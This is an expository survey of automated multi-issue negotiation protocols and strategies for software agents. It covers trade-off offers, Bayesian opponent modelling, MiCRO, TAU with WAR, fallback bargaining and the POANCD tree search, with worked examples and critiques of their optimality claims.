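When items cannot be divided, the offering agent can no longer adjust a share until the other agent is just satisfied. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, give an example with two items, two rounds and values that halve after the first round. The first agent values the items at 3 and 1, and the second values them at 1 and 5. By waiting, the second agent could get both items, which would then be worth 3 to it, half of 6. The first agent therefore keeps the item it values at 3 and gives away the other, which is worth 5 to the second agent. That is 2 more than the second agent needed to accept, but the first agent cannot offer only part of the item.

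With more items, the offering agent has to find the set it values least among those worth enough to the other agent. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable combination of objects into a bag of limited size. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so calculating the equilibrium offers is also NP-hard, even when the agents know everything about each other. If the items are divisible, the agent can give them up in order of the ratio of its own loss to the other agent's gain, lowest first, as in the three-issue example.

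Fatima and colleagues get around this with a known approximation method for the knapsack problem. For a relative error of ε, m items and n rounds, the number of steps is proportional to nm/ε². With 20 items, 10 rounds and an error of 5%, that is on the order of 80,000 steps. They prove that the approximate offers form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain more than a small amount by playing differently. If the items come up one at a time, and each item's value is random between 0 and 1 until it comes up, the expected loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of items. The loss per item therefore shrinks as the number of items grows.

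The calculation relies on additive values. With complements, how much an agent loses by giving away an item depends on what else is in the package, so the agent cannot assign each item the single loss and single gain that the knapsack method requires.

### Offers that resemble the other side's last one

Lai and Sycara (2009), in *A Generic Framework for Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation*, concluded from a survey that incomplete information, Pareto optimality and tractability all needed further study. An agent that doesn't know the other's values cannot compute the best package, but it can look for offers that are no worse for itself and might suit the other side better.

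Faratin and colleagues use trade-off moves. An agent considers the offers worth exactly as much to it as its own last offer and picks the one most similar to the other agent's last offer. The idea is that the other agent has just asked for something it likes, so it will probably like similar things.

In their example, a car dealer offers a green car for £27,000, delivered in 10 weeks. The customer asks for a yellow one for £21,000, delivered at once. On the dealer's scale from 0 to 1, its own offer is worth 0.558 and the customer's is worth 0.19. The dealer generates three counteroffers, each also worth 0.558 to it:

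| Colour | Price | Delivery | Similarity to the customer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | £28,132 | 5 weeks | 0.839 |
| Red | £26,568 | 12 weeks | 0.828 |
| Violet | £28,506 | 7 weeks | 0.751 |

It chooses the yellow car. The customer would pay £1,132 more than in the dealer's first offer, but would get its requested colour five weeks sooner. The dealer can only guess whether the customer prefers this.

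The similarity score is a weighted sum over the issues. It depends on knowledge of the subject being negotiated, such as how warm or visible each colour is, and on an estimate of how much each issue matters to the other agent. To find a similar offer, the agent starts from the other's last offer and moves in small steps towards offers it values as much as its own. At each step it generates several random candidates and keeps the most similar one.

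Faratin and colleagues tested the method on price, quality, time and penalty. When the search used 40 steps with 100 candidates per step, the new offer was better for the other agent than the old one, but with only 5 candidates per step it was usually worse. Knowing how the other agent ranked the issues by importance worked about as well as knowing its exact weights. Wrong weights did more harm than assuming that all issues were equally important.

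Agents also negotiated to the end, with a deadline of 20 offers. The best results came when both agents made trade-off moves and lowered their demands slightly only when they got stuck, which took 19 rounds. When one agent only conceded and the other alternated between conceding and trade-off moves, they finished in 12 rounds, but their values added up to 1.076. A pair that came closer to using trade-off moves throughout reached a total of 1.27. These numbers come from single runs with one set of weights.

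The similarity score is an unreliable guide to the other agent's preferences when that agent has complements. Suppose agent 1 values each of the four items at 1 with no bonus, while agent 2 keeps its preferences from the four-item example. Agent 2 has asked for everything, and agent 1 insists on two items. All six even splits are worth the same to agent 1, and each matches agent 2's demand on exactly two items, so they all score the same. To agent 2, the split that gives it w and x is worth 10, the one that gives it y and z is worth 4, and the other four are worth 3 each. If agent 2 lowers its demand to w, x and y, three splits tie for most similar, and two of them are worth only 3 to it.

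Faratin and colleagues acknowledge that their search algorithm requires additive values, although the general idea of trade-off moves does not. An agent with complements could still list all the offers it values equally, but it would need a measure of similarity that accounted for the combinations the other agent values.

### Several offers at once

An agent that values several offers equally loses nothing by sending more than one of them. *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008) describes a protocol in which one agent makes a limited number of offers at once. The other picks the best of them and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects, the roles switch.

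An agent starts with the offers that meet its current target and picks the one closest to the other agent's best previous offer. It then adds several random offers close to that one. This lets the agents explore the area around each other's demands without revealing any values. If an agent says which offer it likes best even when it rejects them all, the other also learns something about how it ranks them.

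In the experiments in *A Decentralized Model for Multi-Attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008), agents reached nearly Pareto-optimal agreements without a mediator, even with complex preferences. This goes further than trade-off moves with additive values. But the method was designed for, and suits, issues that can vary continuously, such as price or delivery time. If a contract is good, one with a slightly later delivery date is usually almost as good, so nearby offers are informative.

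When items are indivisible complements, offers close to a good one can be very bad. The full swap is worth 10 to each agent, but giving any one of its items to the other agent instead leaves one of them with a value of 1. Agents that tried offers close to the swap would see no sign of it. Sending more offers per turn doesn't avoid the communication bound, because in the worst case the agents still need just as many offers in total.

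### Learning the other agent's preferences

A series of offers can reveal more about an agent's preferences than any single offer. If an agent keeps asking for a low price while giving way on delivery, price probably matters more to it than delivery.

Jonker and Robu, in *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information*, turned this into a rule for selling cars. The buyer may reveal how important some features are, and the seller guesses the rest from the first few bids. Each feature has five quality levels, from "good" to "none". A feature gets 6 points if the buyer has not moved on it, 3 if the buyer has dropped two levels, and 0.5 if the buyer has dropped four. The seller then divides the remaining importance in proportion to the points, so three features with these scores would get 63%, 32% and 5% of it.

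Three bids were usually enough, and in their tests the agents reached agreements on or near the Pareto-optimal frontier. However, the points were fitted to the car example, so they may need changing for other negotiations.

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) presents a more general method. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its opponent's preferences. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and specifies whether the opponent prefers more, less, or some value in between on each issue. With four issues, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from most to least important.

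The agent also needs some idea of how much each of the opponent's offers is worth to the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent starts near its favourite outcome and concedes steadily, so that its offer in round t is worth about 1 − 0.05t to it. After each offer, the agent works out how much that offer would be worth to the opponent under each hypothesis. The closer this is to the expected value, the more probable the hypothesis becomes. In round 3, the expected value is 0.85. If the offer would be worth 0.85 under one hypothesis and 0.55 under another, the first becomes about seven times more probable relative to the second, assuming the agent sets the typical error at 0.15.

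The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of issues, so the method needs an approximation for larger negotiations. Five issues with five possible shapes each give 120 rankings and 3,125 combinations of shapes, or 375,000 hypotheses.

The agent can then concede on an issue that matters more to the opponent than to itself, in exchange for a gain on one that matters more to itself. This also helps it avoid changes that make the offer worse for both sides.

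A model of this kind cannot represent complements, because every hypothesis is a weighted sum. In the four-item example, agent 2 might ask for all four items, then w, x and y, then w, x and z, and finally just w and x. Under an additive model, these offers imply that w and x are the most important items. The average weights over all the rankings that put w and x first are 0.35 each for w and x, and 0.15 each for y and z.

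| Agent 2 receives | Predicted share of its highest value | True share |
|---|---|---|
| w, x | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| w, y | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The model's estimate for the swap is almost exactly right, but it greatly overestimates the value of bundles that contain only one half of the pair. An agent using it would expect agent 2 to accept w and y, but agent 2 would rather have no deal.

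The assumption about concessions can also mislead the agent. If an opponent repeats the same offer for ten rounds, the expected value of that offer falls by 0.5, although the opponent's preferences haven't changed. The model then favours hypotheses under which the opponent doesn't much like what it keeps asking for. Chang and Fujita point out in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation* that most methods for learning preferences make strong assumptions of this kind, so they don't work for every type of opponent.

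### The yearly competition and the faults of the protocol

Researchers compare strategies for alternating offers at the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held every year since 2010. In its best-known format, two agents with private preferences negotiate over several issues. Many of the competing strategies are available on the software platforms GENIUS and NegMAS, so researchers can test new agents against them.

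Mohammad sees these hundreds of strategies as a symptom of the protocol's main weakness. Almost none of them has proven guarantees. Researchers usually test a strategy on a set of negotiation problems, and the results may not carry over to other problems or opponents. MiCRO, a simple strategy, is one of the few with proven guarantees.

He also faults the protocol for rewarding wasted time, because an agent that stalls successfully is likely to get more concessions from the other. In some evaluations, more than 75% of offers were repeats. Each repeat uses up a turn without testing a new outcome, which is a problem when there are many outcomes and few are good for both sides.

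Agents will also hesitate to make an unusual offer just to see the reaction, because any offer may become the agreement as soon as the other side accepts it. Some versions of the protocol let the agent that made the accepted offer withdraw it at the last moment. Mohammad thinks this reduces the problem, but knows of no way to show that it eliminates it.

His alternative, called TAU, changes both rules. An agent that repeats an offer has to keep repeating it until the negotiation ends, so it cannot stall and then resume bargaining. An outcome becomes the agreement only when both agents have offered it and both have accepted it, so the other agent's acceptance does not bind an agent to its own offer unless it accepts that outcome too. The drawback is that the agents reveal more about their preferences.

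## Can agents reach an efficient deal by working down their own rankings?

An agent can make sensible offers without modelling its opponent, as long as it can rank the outcomes by its own preferences. In several methods, the agents start at the top of their own lists and move down at the same pace until some outcome has come up on both lists. Because the agents rank complete outcomes, complements cause no special difficulty.

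### Fallback bargaining

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour named the basic procedure fallback bargaining in 2001. Both agents rank all the outcomes. If they have the same first choice, that is the result. If not, each adds its second choice, then its third, and so on until some outcome is on both lists. The idea is older than this name, and *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) lists several other names for it, including the Rawlsian arbitration rule, after the philosopher John Rawls and his concern for whoever is worst off.

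In the four-item example, agent 1 would most like to hold everything. Its second and third choices are to hold y, z and one other item, and its fourth is the full swap. The swap is also fourth on agent 2's list, after three outcomes that agent 1 ranks at the bottom, so it is the first outcome both agents reach as they work down their lists.

If no agent is indifferent between two outcomes, the meeting point is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose the lists first meet at an outcome P when each has d entries, and some other outcome Q is at least as good as P for both agents. Without ties, both agents strictly prefer Q, so Q is above P on both lists. But then both lists already contained Q when they had d − 1 entries, so they would have met earlier, which is a contradiction.

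This can fail when rankings contain ties. Suppose agent 1 likes a best, is indifferent between b and c, and happens to list b before c, while agent 2 ranks c first, b second and a third. The lists meet at b after two steps, but c is just as good for agent 1 and better for agent 2, so b is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Ties are common when agents divide items, because an agent with no use for an item is indifferent between any two bundles that differ only in that item.

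The procedure never takes an agent far into the lower half of its list. With 16 outcomes, the agents' top nine choices must overlap, so they find a shared outcome by ninth place. An agent can also refuse to go below the point where it would prefer no deal, and wait there while the other continues. The agents still find a deal whenever both prefer some outcome to no deal, because that outcome lies above each agent's stopping point.

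Sometimes two outcomes first appear on both lists at the same step. Suppose again that the four exchanges listed for Nash's barter example are the only possible ones, with gains for Bill and Jack of (18, 0), (14, 4), (12, 5) and (8, 6). Bill ranks them in that order and Jack in the reverse order. After three steps, both lists contain (14, 4) and (12, 5).

Each of them can then gain by exaggerating what he needs:

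| | Jack is honest | Jack claims to need a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill is honest | (14, 4) or (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Bill claims to need a gain of 14 | (14, 4) | no deal |

An agent gains by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie they get nothing. Lying is riskier still when preferences are private, because neither agent knows how much the other can give up.

Agents that know each other's rankings can also reach a fallback outcome by bargaining. In one such game, they take turns proposing an outcome, each rejected outcome is eliminated, and the last one left becomes the agreement. De Clippel and Eliaz cite a proof by the economist Nejat Anbarci that this game ends at a fallback outcome if both agents play as well as possible. In the barter example, it ends at (12, 5) if Bill proposes first. The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service recommends a similar procedure to parties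 choosing an arbitrator. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) gives a similar result for an offer protocol between agents that know each other's rankings and prefer any agreement to none.

### MiCRO: one new offer for each new offer

When preferences are private, the agents can move down their lists by making offers. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (de Jonge, 2022) introduced a strategy of this kind for the alternating offers protocol. It is called MiCRO, for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. Before the talks, the agent sorts all outcomes from best to worst for itself. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, set out the rules it then follows:

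- If the agent has made no more different offers than it has received, it offers the next outcome on its list. If it is ahead, it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.
- If the next outcome on its list is worth less than its disagreement value, it repeats an earlier offer instead.
- It accepts an offer that is worth at least as much to it as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make, and at least its disagreement value. The lowest offer it is willing to make is the next one on its list, or its latest new offer if it is ahead.

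Here is the four-item example when both agents use MiCRO and agent 1 begins:

| Offer | Made by | Agent 1 would hold | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Least the other agent would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 | w, x, y, z | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | agent 2 | nothing | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | agent 1 | w, y, z | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | agent 2 | y | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | agent 1 | x, y, z | 12 | 1 | 12 |
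| 6 | agent 2 | z | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | agent 1 | y, z | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Agent 2 accepts agent 1's fourth offer because its own next offer would have been the same swap. A MiCRO agent doesn't estimate the other agent's values, and it only needs to rank its own, not put numbers on them.

If both agents use MiCRO and neither has ties in its ranking, every agreement is Pareto-optimal, for the same reason as in fallback bargaining. Both agents would already have offered any outcome they both preferred to the agreement, and the agent who offered it first would have accepted it when the other offered it.

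When the lists meet at two outcomes at once, the agreement depends on who makes the first offer. In the barter example, Bill and Jack agree on (12, 5) if Bill goes first and on (14, 4) if Jack does, so going first is a disadvantage.

MiCRO can also fail where fallback bargaining succeeds. Suppose agent 2 would accept only its first choice, which is fifth on agent 1's list but still better for agent 1 than no deal. Agent 2 makes that offer and can then only repeat it. Agent 1 makes two different offers, which is more than agent 2 has made, so it starts repeating too. The talks fail because agent 1 never offers its fifth choice.

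### What de Jonge proved and measured

De Jonge's 2024 results on MiCRO's theoretical properties therefore depend on certain conditions. According to Mohammad, one result covers balanced scenarios, in which the agents can meet after almost the same number of concessions. In these scenarios, MiCRO always finds a deal if a mutually beneficial one exists, and the deal is Pareto-optimal and in a certain sense fair. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, de Jonge also proved that MiCRO is optimal among a class of strategies called consistent, under conditions that typically hold in the yearly competition for negotiating agents.

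The optimality result needs some restriction on the strategies, because a MiCRO agent treats every new offer as a concession. Suppose Bill and Jack could also propose three exchanges that would leave both of them worse off. If Bill uses MiCRO, Jack can offer those three, which Bill will refuse, and give up nothing while Bill moves down from (18, 0) to (8, 6), Jack's favourite.

In de Jonge's experiments, MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants of the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions, although it learns nothing about its opponent and has no settings to adjust. It then came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023.

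One reason MiCRO doesn't always win, according to De Jonge (2022) in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, is that it cannot exploit weak opponents, although opponents can hardly exploit it either. MiCRO matches each concession even when the opponent would have kept conceding without it. This lowers its tournament score, which is its average over all opponents. A later analysis of the 2022 entries examined which strategies would be stable if everyone used them, and MiCRO formed the best such equilibrium.

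De Jonge concludes that the traditional test problems, which have additive values, are too simple and that researchers should stop using them. If an agent that ignores its opponent's preferences can beat agents that try to learn them, the problems offer little reward for learning. The results could also mean that the learning agents were not very good at learning. Either way, the problems suit MiCRO because they have few enough outcomes to sort and usually meet the conditions of the optimality theorem. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, who extended the strategy to three agents, stress that it is meant as a benchmark for other strategies and for test problems, not for practical use.

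### TAU and WAR: beginning with offers nobody should want

Under the TAU protocol, which Mohammad (2024) introduced in *Generalized Bargaining Protocols*, agents can safely offer an outcome early, because it becomes the agreement only after both of them have offered and accepted it.

Mohammad pairs TAU with a strategy called WAR, for Wasting Accepting Rational. An agent that uses it accepts any offer worth at least its disagreement value and makes its own offers in this order:

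1. It offers every outcome that is worse for it than no deal, in random order.
2. It offers the remaining outcomes from best to worst.
3. When it has none left, it repeats its last offer.

Under alternating offers, the first step could leave the agent with a bad deal, since the other agent could accept one of these offers. Under TAU the step is safe, because an agent using WAR never accepts such an outcome when the other agent offers it.

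The wasted offers have a purpose. If there are K outcomes and an agent finds R of them no worse than no deal, it offers the r-th best on turn

$$K-R+r.$$

An agent with few acceptable outcomes therefore wastes more turns and starts conceding later. Suppose there are 16 outcomes, of which agent 1 would accept eight and agent 2 only three. Agent 2's first choice is unacceptable to agent 1, so only its other two can become the agreement:

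| Outcome | Place on agent 1's list | Place on agent 2's list | Agent 1 offers it on turn | Agent 2 offers it on turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 12 | 15 |

With WAR, they agree on Q on turn 15. With MiCRO, they would agree after three new offers each on P, which is agent 1's favourite and the worst outcome agent 2 can accept. In effect, WAR counts how many places each agent ranks an outcome above no deal, and picks the outcome where the smaller of the two counts is as large as possible. Mohammad compares this with a solution by the economist Ehud Kalai, which equalizes the two sides' gains over no deal. WAR does the same with places in a ranking.

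In the four-item example, each agent first offers the nine allocations it values below 4. It then works down from its favourite and reaches the swap on turn 13. The agents agree after 26 offers, compared with seven under MiCRO.

Mohammad states that WAR is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when both agents use it, meaning that neither can gain by deviating, given what it currently believes about the other. Agents that use WAR always reach an acceptable, Pareto-optimal agreement if there is one, without knowing anything about each other's preferences. The claim covers two agents and a finite list of outcomes, provided that no outcome ties with the final agreement for one agent but not for the other. The example with a, b and c fails this condition because c ties with b for agent 1 only. The four-item example meets it because no other outcome is worth exactly 10 to either agent.

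The 2025 paper only outlines the argument, and its rules seem to let a player gain by departing from WAR. In the barter example, if Bill begins and both use WAR, they agree on (12, 5). But Bill could offer (14, 4), see that Jack accepts it, and repeat it for the rest of the talks. Jack would work down his list until he offered (14, 4) himself, which would complete the agreement. The outlined rules don't prevent this, so the equilibrium claim appears to need a further condition, such as a penalty for repeating an offer.

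Mohammad reports that in practice TAU with WAR is fairer and faster than leading strategies for alternating offers, and that its only disadvantage is that the agents reveal more. In the four-item example, agent 1 answers 13 different offers before the talks end, so agent 2 learns whether agent 1 would prefer each of those 13 allocations, out of 16, to no deal.

### Equal steps can be unequal losses

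Moving down a list at the same pace is only fair if a step costs both agents about the same. Here is a case where it doesn't:

| Outcome | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 98 |
| G | 10 | 99 |
| H | 9 | 100 |

Each agent gives up its first choice, and they agree on G. MiCRO also ends at G, whichever agent starts. G is Pareto-optimal, but this single concession lowers agent 1's value by 90 and agent 2's by 1. If both agents get 0 without a deal, the Nash solution is F, where the product of gains is 9,800, compared with 990 for G. Both procedures miss F because rankings omit the size of the gap between agent 1's values of 100 and 10. Differences in units are not the cause, since multiplying all of agent 1's values by a positive constant would still leave F as the Nash solution.

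When a method uses only rankings, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it feels. But calling the result fair requires treating each place on one agent's list as equal to the same place on the other's. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) makes a similar point about matching markets. Matching rules often use only rankings, but researchers judge the results by how many people got their first, second or third choice, which is one particular way of turning rankings into numbers. Fallback bargaining depends less on such a scale than adding up the agents' places would because, as de Clippel and Eliaz point out, its result stays the same however many points each place is worth, as long as both agents use the same scale.

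Adding outcomes to the list can also change the deal. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) defines ranks in fallback bargaining by counting only the outcomes on offer, so a new outcome can change the ranks even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Bill and Jack also list three variants of (18, 0) that differ only in the day of the handover. Bill's first four choices are now versions of the same exchange. One of them is also Jack's fourth choice, so they agree on it, and Jack's gain falls from 4 or 5 to nothing. If they had added three variants of (8, 6) instead, Jack would have got his favourite exchange.

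Adding an outcome that nobody should choose can change the result. If agent 1 prefers F to G and agent 2 prefers G to F, the lists meet at both. If we then add an outcome that is worse than G for both agents, but that agent 2 still prefers to F, F moves down agent 2's list and G becomes the only result. De Clippel and Eliaz see this as an advantage of the procedure, because they want to explain why people behave the same way when they choose between products. In a negotiation, it lets whoever draws up the list of outcomes influence the result.

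Adding variants does little harm if it lengthens both agents' rankings evenly. An extra item that neither agent cares about splits every outcome into two versions, and the agents still end up with a version of one of the original results. The risk is greater when an issue that matters mostly to one side has many more possible values than the other issues, for example if the agents can set the price to the penny but choose between only two delivery dates.

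### Lists that are too long

A MiCRO agent has to sort every outcome before the negotiation begins. With 20 items there are about a million outcomes, which a laptop can sort in about a second. Storing the list would take about 5.5 terabytes with 40 items and more than eight million terabytes with 60.

An agent may be able to generate its best outcomes one at a time, without writing out the whole list, but it still has to offer each one. Suppose two agents negotiate over 40 items that form ten separate copies of the four-item example. The best deal, with all ten swaps, is worth 100 to each. But an agent gets at least 100 from any outcome that gives it one of its four favourite allocations in every group, and there are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 such outcomes. No outcome is worth more than 100 to both agents, so at least one of them has to make more than a million offers before the two have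 an offer in common. If the agents knew that the groups were independent, they could settle each one separately, with 70 offers in total.

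## Can agents search a tree of options without showing their preferences?

An agent that works down a full ranking of outcomes has to offer them one by one, even when thousands differ only in details. Agents can save effort by agreeing on part of an outcome first. If both are willing to consider PCs with an Intel processor, they can compare operating systems for those PCs and leave PCs with other processors for later.

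This approach goes back to two protocols by Saha and Sen. With the 2006 protocol, if both agents are rational and have the same ordinal preferences, the agreement is Pareto-optimal and envy-free, and the agents reveal very little. Otherwise, the agreement is still envy-free but only close to optimal. With the 2007 protocol, the agents search the possible allocations together and reach an efficient one after visiting only some of them. Li and colleagues extended this joint search beyond the division of items in their "Protocol to reach Optimal agreement in Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains" (POANCD).

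### Writing preferences as small tables

An agent needs a compact way to store preferences over many outcomes. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, propose conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. For each issue, the agent states which other issues affect its preference, and then which value it prefers in each case. In the example of the research group choosing a standard PC, one member's CP-net might be:

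| Issue | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | nothing | Intel over AMD |
| Operating system | processor | Windows over Linux with Intel, Linux over Windows with AMD |

Each preference holds when everything else stays the same. The three preferences are enough to rank all four PCs. Intel with Windows beats Intel with Linux (second row), which beats AMD with Linux (first row), which beats AMD with Windows (second row).

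With 20 two-valued issues that each depend on at most two others, a CP-net needs no more than 80 statements, although there are over a million outcomes. When some issues are already settled, the agent can also easily find the best outcome by going through the remaining issues, starting with those that depend on no others, and giving each one its preferred value.

This brevity means a CP-net can leave outcomes unranked. Suppose the member also prefers a large monitor to a small one, whatever the processor. The three preferences don't determine whether an Intel PC with a small monitor is better than an AMD PC with a large one. The two outcomes are incomparable, which is different from being equally good.

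CP-nets are a poor fit for dividing items when an agent always wants more items. In the four-item example, agent 1's CP-net would show only that having each item is better than not having it. It would not rank the pair y and z, worth 10 to agent 1, above the pair w and x, worth 4. POANCD also works with numerical values, so agents with complements can use their value formulas instead.

### Growing the tree

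In the first phase of POANCD, two agents build a tree whose leaves are partial outcomes:

1. A random device puts the issues in order. The tree starts with one leaf for each value of the first issue.
2. In each round, each agent privately proposes one leaf that it has not proposed before.
3. A leaf opens when both agents have proposed it, in the same round or in different ones. New leaves take its place, one for each value of the next issue.
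4. The phase ends when both agents have proposed the same complete outcome, which becomes an initial agreement.

To choose a leaf, an agent finds the best complete outcome that each available leaf still allows, called its best completion, and proposes the leaf whose best completion it likes most. The agent can always return to an older leaf if the current branch begins to look worse.

In the last round, one agent may complete an agreement while the other opens a different leaf. The agent that opened the leaf must then name its own best completion of it, and the other agent may add that outcome to the initial agreements. Li and colleagues include this rule for fairness, because the agent that completed the agreement may prefer the second outcome.

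In the second phase, the agents try to improve each initial agreement. Each agent goes through the leaves it has not proposed and lists the best completions that it ranks equal to the agreement or cannot compare with it. The other agent may replace the agreement with its favourite from this list. If several agreements remain at the end, the agents pick one at random.

### A negotiation in five rounds

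Li and colleagues work through a case with three issues, each with the value 1 or 0, so that 101 means that the first and third issues have the value 1 and the second has the value 0. The agents' preferences are:

- Agent 1 likes 111 best, then 101, then 001, then the rest.
- Agent 2's ranking is 100, 000, 001, 101, 111, 011, 010, 110.

A dot marks an issue that is still open. The agents take the issues in order from left to right.

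| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Its best completion | Agent 2 proposes | Its best completion | Leaves that open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1·· | 111 | 1·· | 100 | 1·· |
| 2 | 11· | 111 | 10· | 100 | none |
| 3 | 10· | 101 | 0·· | 000 | 10· |
| 4 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 5 | 0·· | 001 | 101 | 101 | 0·· and agreement on 101 |

In round 5, agent 2 completes the agreement on 101 while agent 1 opens 0··. Agent 1 therefore names its best completion of that leaf, 001. Agent 2 prefers 001 to 101 and adds it. In the second phase, neither agent has anything to list, because each finds all its remaining leaves worse than both agreements. The agents then toss a coin between 101 and 001.

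Fallback bargaining would have given a different result, 001, which is each agent's third choice and the only outcome in both agents' top three. In the tree, the agents use some of their proposals on partial outcomes and no longer move down their rankings in step. This made 101 a possible result, even though it is agent 1's second choice but only agent 2's fourth.

The second phase matters when an agent ranks two outcomes equally. With a single issue, phase one of POANCD is the same as fallback bargaining. In the earlier case with outcomes a, b and c, it could therefore also end at b, which is only weakly Pareto-optimal. In phase two, agent 1 would then list c as equally good as b, and agent 2 would choose c.

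The protocol also works with the value formulas of the four-item example. The agents decide who gets each item, one at a time, and reach the full swap in round 12. MiCRO needed seven offers, so searching the tree is no faster in a case this small.

Li and colleagues do not give the agents disagreement values, but they are simple to add. As in fallback bargaining, an agent can stop proposing when everything it has left to propose is worse for it than no deal, while the other agent continues.

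### Is the agreement optimal?

Li and colleagues first argue that the initial agreements are weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose the agents agree on P, but both prefer Q. Some leaf of the tree contains Q, and each agent values its best completion of that leaf at least as much as Q. Both agents should therefore have proposed that leaf, or leaves further down the same branch, before P. The leaf would then have opened, and P would not have been the first agreement.

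The argument doesn't account for the timing of the proposals. One agent may propose P before the other agent has opened the branch that contains Q. Once that branch opens, the first agent may have several new leaves to propose before Q. Meanwhile, the second agent can end the phase by proposing P.

For example, suppose the agents are choosing between suppliers M and N, which each offer models 1 to 4. Agent 1 ranks M1 first, then N1, N2, N3, M2 and the rest. Agent 2 ranks M3 first, then M4, N3, M2 and the rest. They choose the supplier first.

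| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M opens |
| 2 | M1 | M3 | |
| 3 | N | M4 | |
| 4 | M2 | N | N opens |
| 5 | N1 | N3 | |
| 6 | N2 | M2 | agreement on M2 |

Both agents prefer N3 to M2, and agent 1 would have proposed N3 in the next round. The second phase does not correct the mistake, because agents list only outcomes that they rank equal to the agreement or cannot compare with it, and agent 1 strictly prefers N3. The initial agreement is therefore not always weakly Pareto-optimal, even if both agents have complete rankings without ties and follow the rules.

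A small change to the rules solves this problem. After the first agreement, the agents could keep proposing until neither has an unproposed leaf that it prefers to the agreement. They would switch to any outcome they had both proposed that was better than the current agreement for one of them and no worse for the other. In the example, they would switch to N3 in round 7. The original argument then works. If both agents still preferred some outcome Q at the end, both would have proposed the leaf containing it. If that leaf was Q itself, the agents would have switched to it. Otherwise, the leaf would have opened.

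If the agents can compare every pair of outcomes, the second phase then also works as intended. Suppose agent 1 ranks Q equal to the agreement and agent 2 prefers Q. Agent 2 has already proposed the leaf containing Q. Agent 1 has not, because the leaf would then have opened, so agent 1 includes Q in its list, provided that it lists every best completion when several tie. Agent 2 picks its favourite from the list, and no outcome can improve on that for one agent without hurting the other.

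### When outcomes are incomparable

Li and colleagues go further, claiming in their main theorem that the final agreement is Pareto-optimal even when agents cannot compare some outcomes. Their definition of Pareto-optimal is stricter than the usual one. Under it, an outcome is not Pareto-optimal if there is an alternative that one agent strictly prefers and that the other agent either finds at least as good or cannot compare with the original.

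Under this definition, there may be no Pareto-optimal outcome. Suppose agent 1 wants Windows on an Intel processor and Linux on an AMD one, but has no preference between the processors. Given the operating system, agent 2 cares only about the processor, and wants AMD with Windows and Intel with Linux.

| Current PC | Better PC | Who prefers it | The other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Windows | AMD, Windows | agent 2 | cannot compare |
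| AMD, Windows | AMD, Linux | agent 1 | cannot compare |
| AMD, Linux | Intel, Linux | agent 2 | cannot compare |
| Intel, Linux | Intel, Windows | agent 1 | cannot compare |

Each PC fails the test because of the next one, and the fourth fails because of the first. No protocol could reach an outcome that passes the test, so the theorem is false as stated. POANCD still stops because the agents go through the second phase only once, but a second pass could replace the outcome they reach.

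The usual definition avoids the problem because it does not count an incomparable outcome as at least as good, so all four PCs are Pareto-optimal. This makes Pareto optimality easy to achieve, and it becomes weaker evidence of a good agreement as an agent leaves more outcomes unranked.

### Honesty and hidden proposals

The agents never report their preferences or see each other's proposals. An agent learns only which leaves have opened, and so which leaves the other agent must have proposed. But whether a leaf opens depends on both agents' proposals, so somebody has to compare them. Li and colleagues describe the protocol as distributed but don't say who does this. A neutral program could keep both lists of proposals and announce the matches, or the agents could use cryptography to compare the lists without a third party. The program would not need to know why an agent made a proposal, but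 it would see every proposal in order. Using one would therefore bring back some of the reliance on a trusted third party that Saha and Sen wanted to avoid.

Li and colleagues also assume that agents follow the recommended strategy. They reason that a rational agent will always go for the best outcome still available, but they do not prove that this is an equilibrium. In the five-round example, both agents could do better by departing from the rules:

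- When agent 1 has to name its best completion of 0··, it could name 011 instead of 001. Agent 2 prefers 101 to 011 and would refuse. Agent 1 would then get 101, its second choice, for certain instead of a coin toss between its second and third choices.
- In round 5, agent 2 could hold back 101 and propose 11·, then 00·, 01· and 001 in the next three rounds. If agent 1 kept to the strategy, they would agree on 001 in round 8. Agent 2 would get its third choice for certain instead of a coin toss between its third and fourth.

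Neither agent could plan these moves reliably, because each would have to guess the other's ranking. Still, agent 1's lie requires little information, since an agent that has to name an outcome it does not want can name one it expects the other to dislike.

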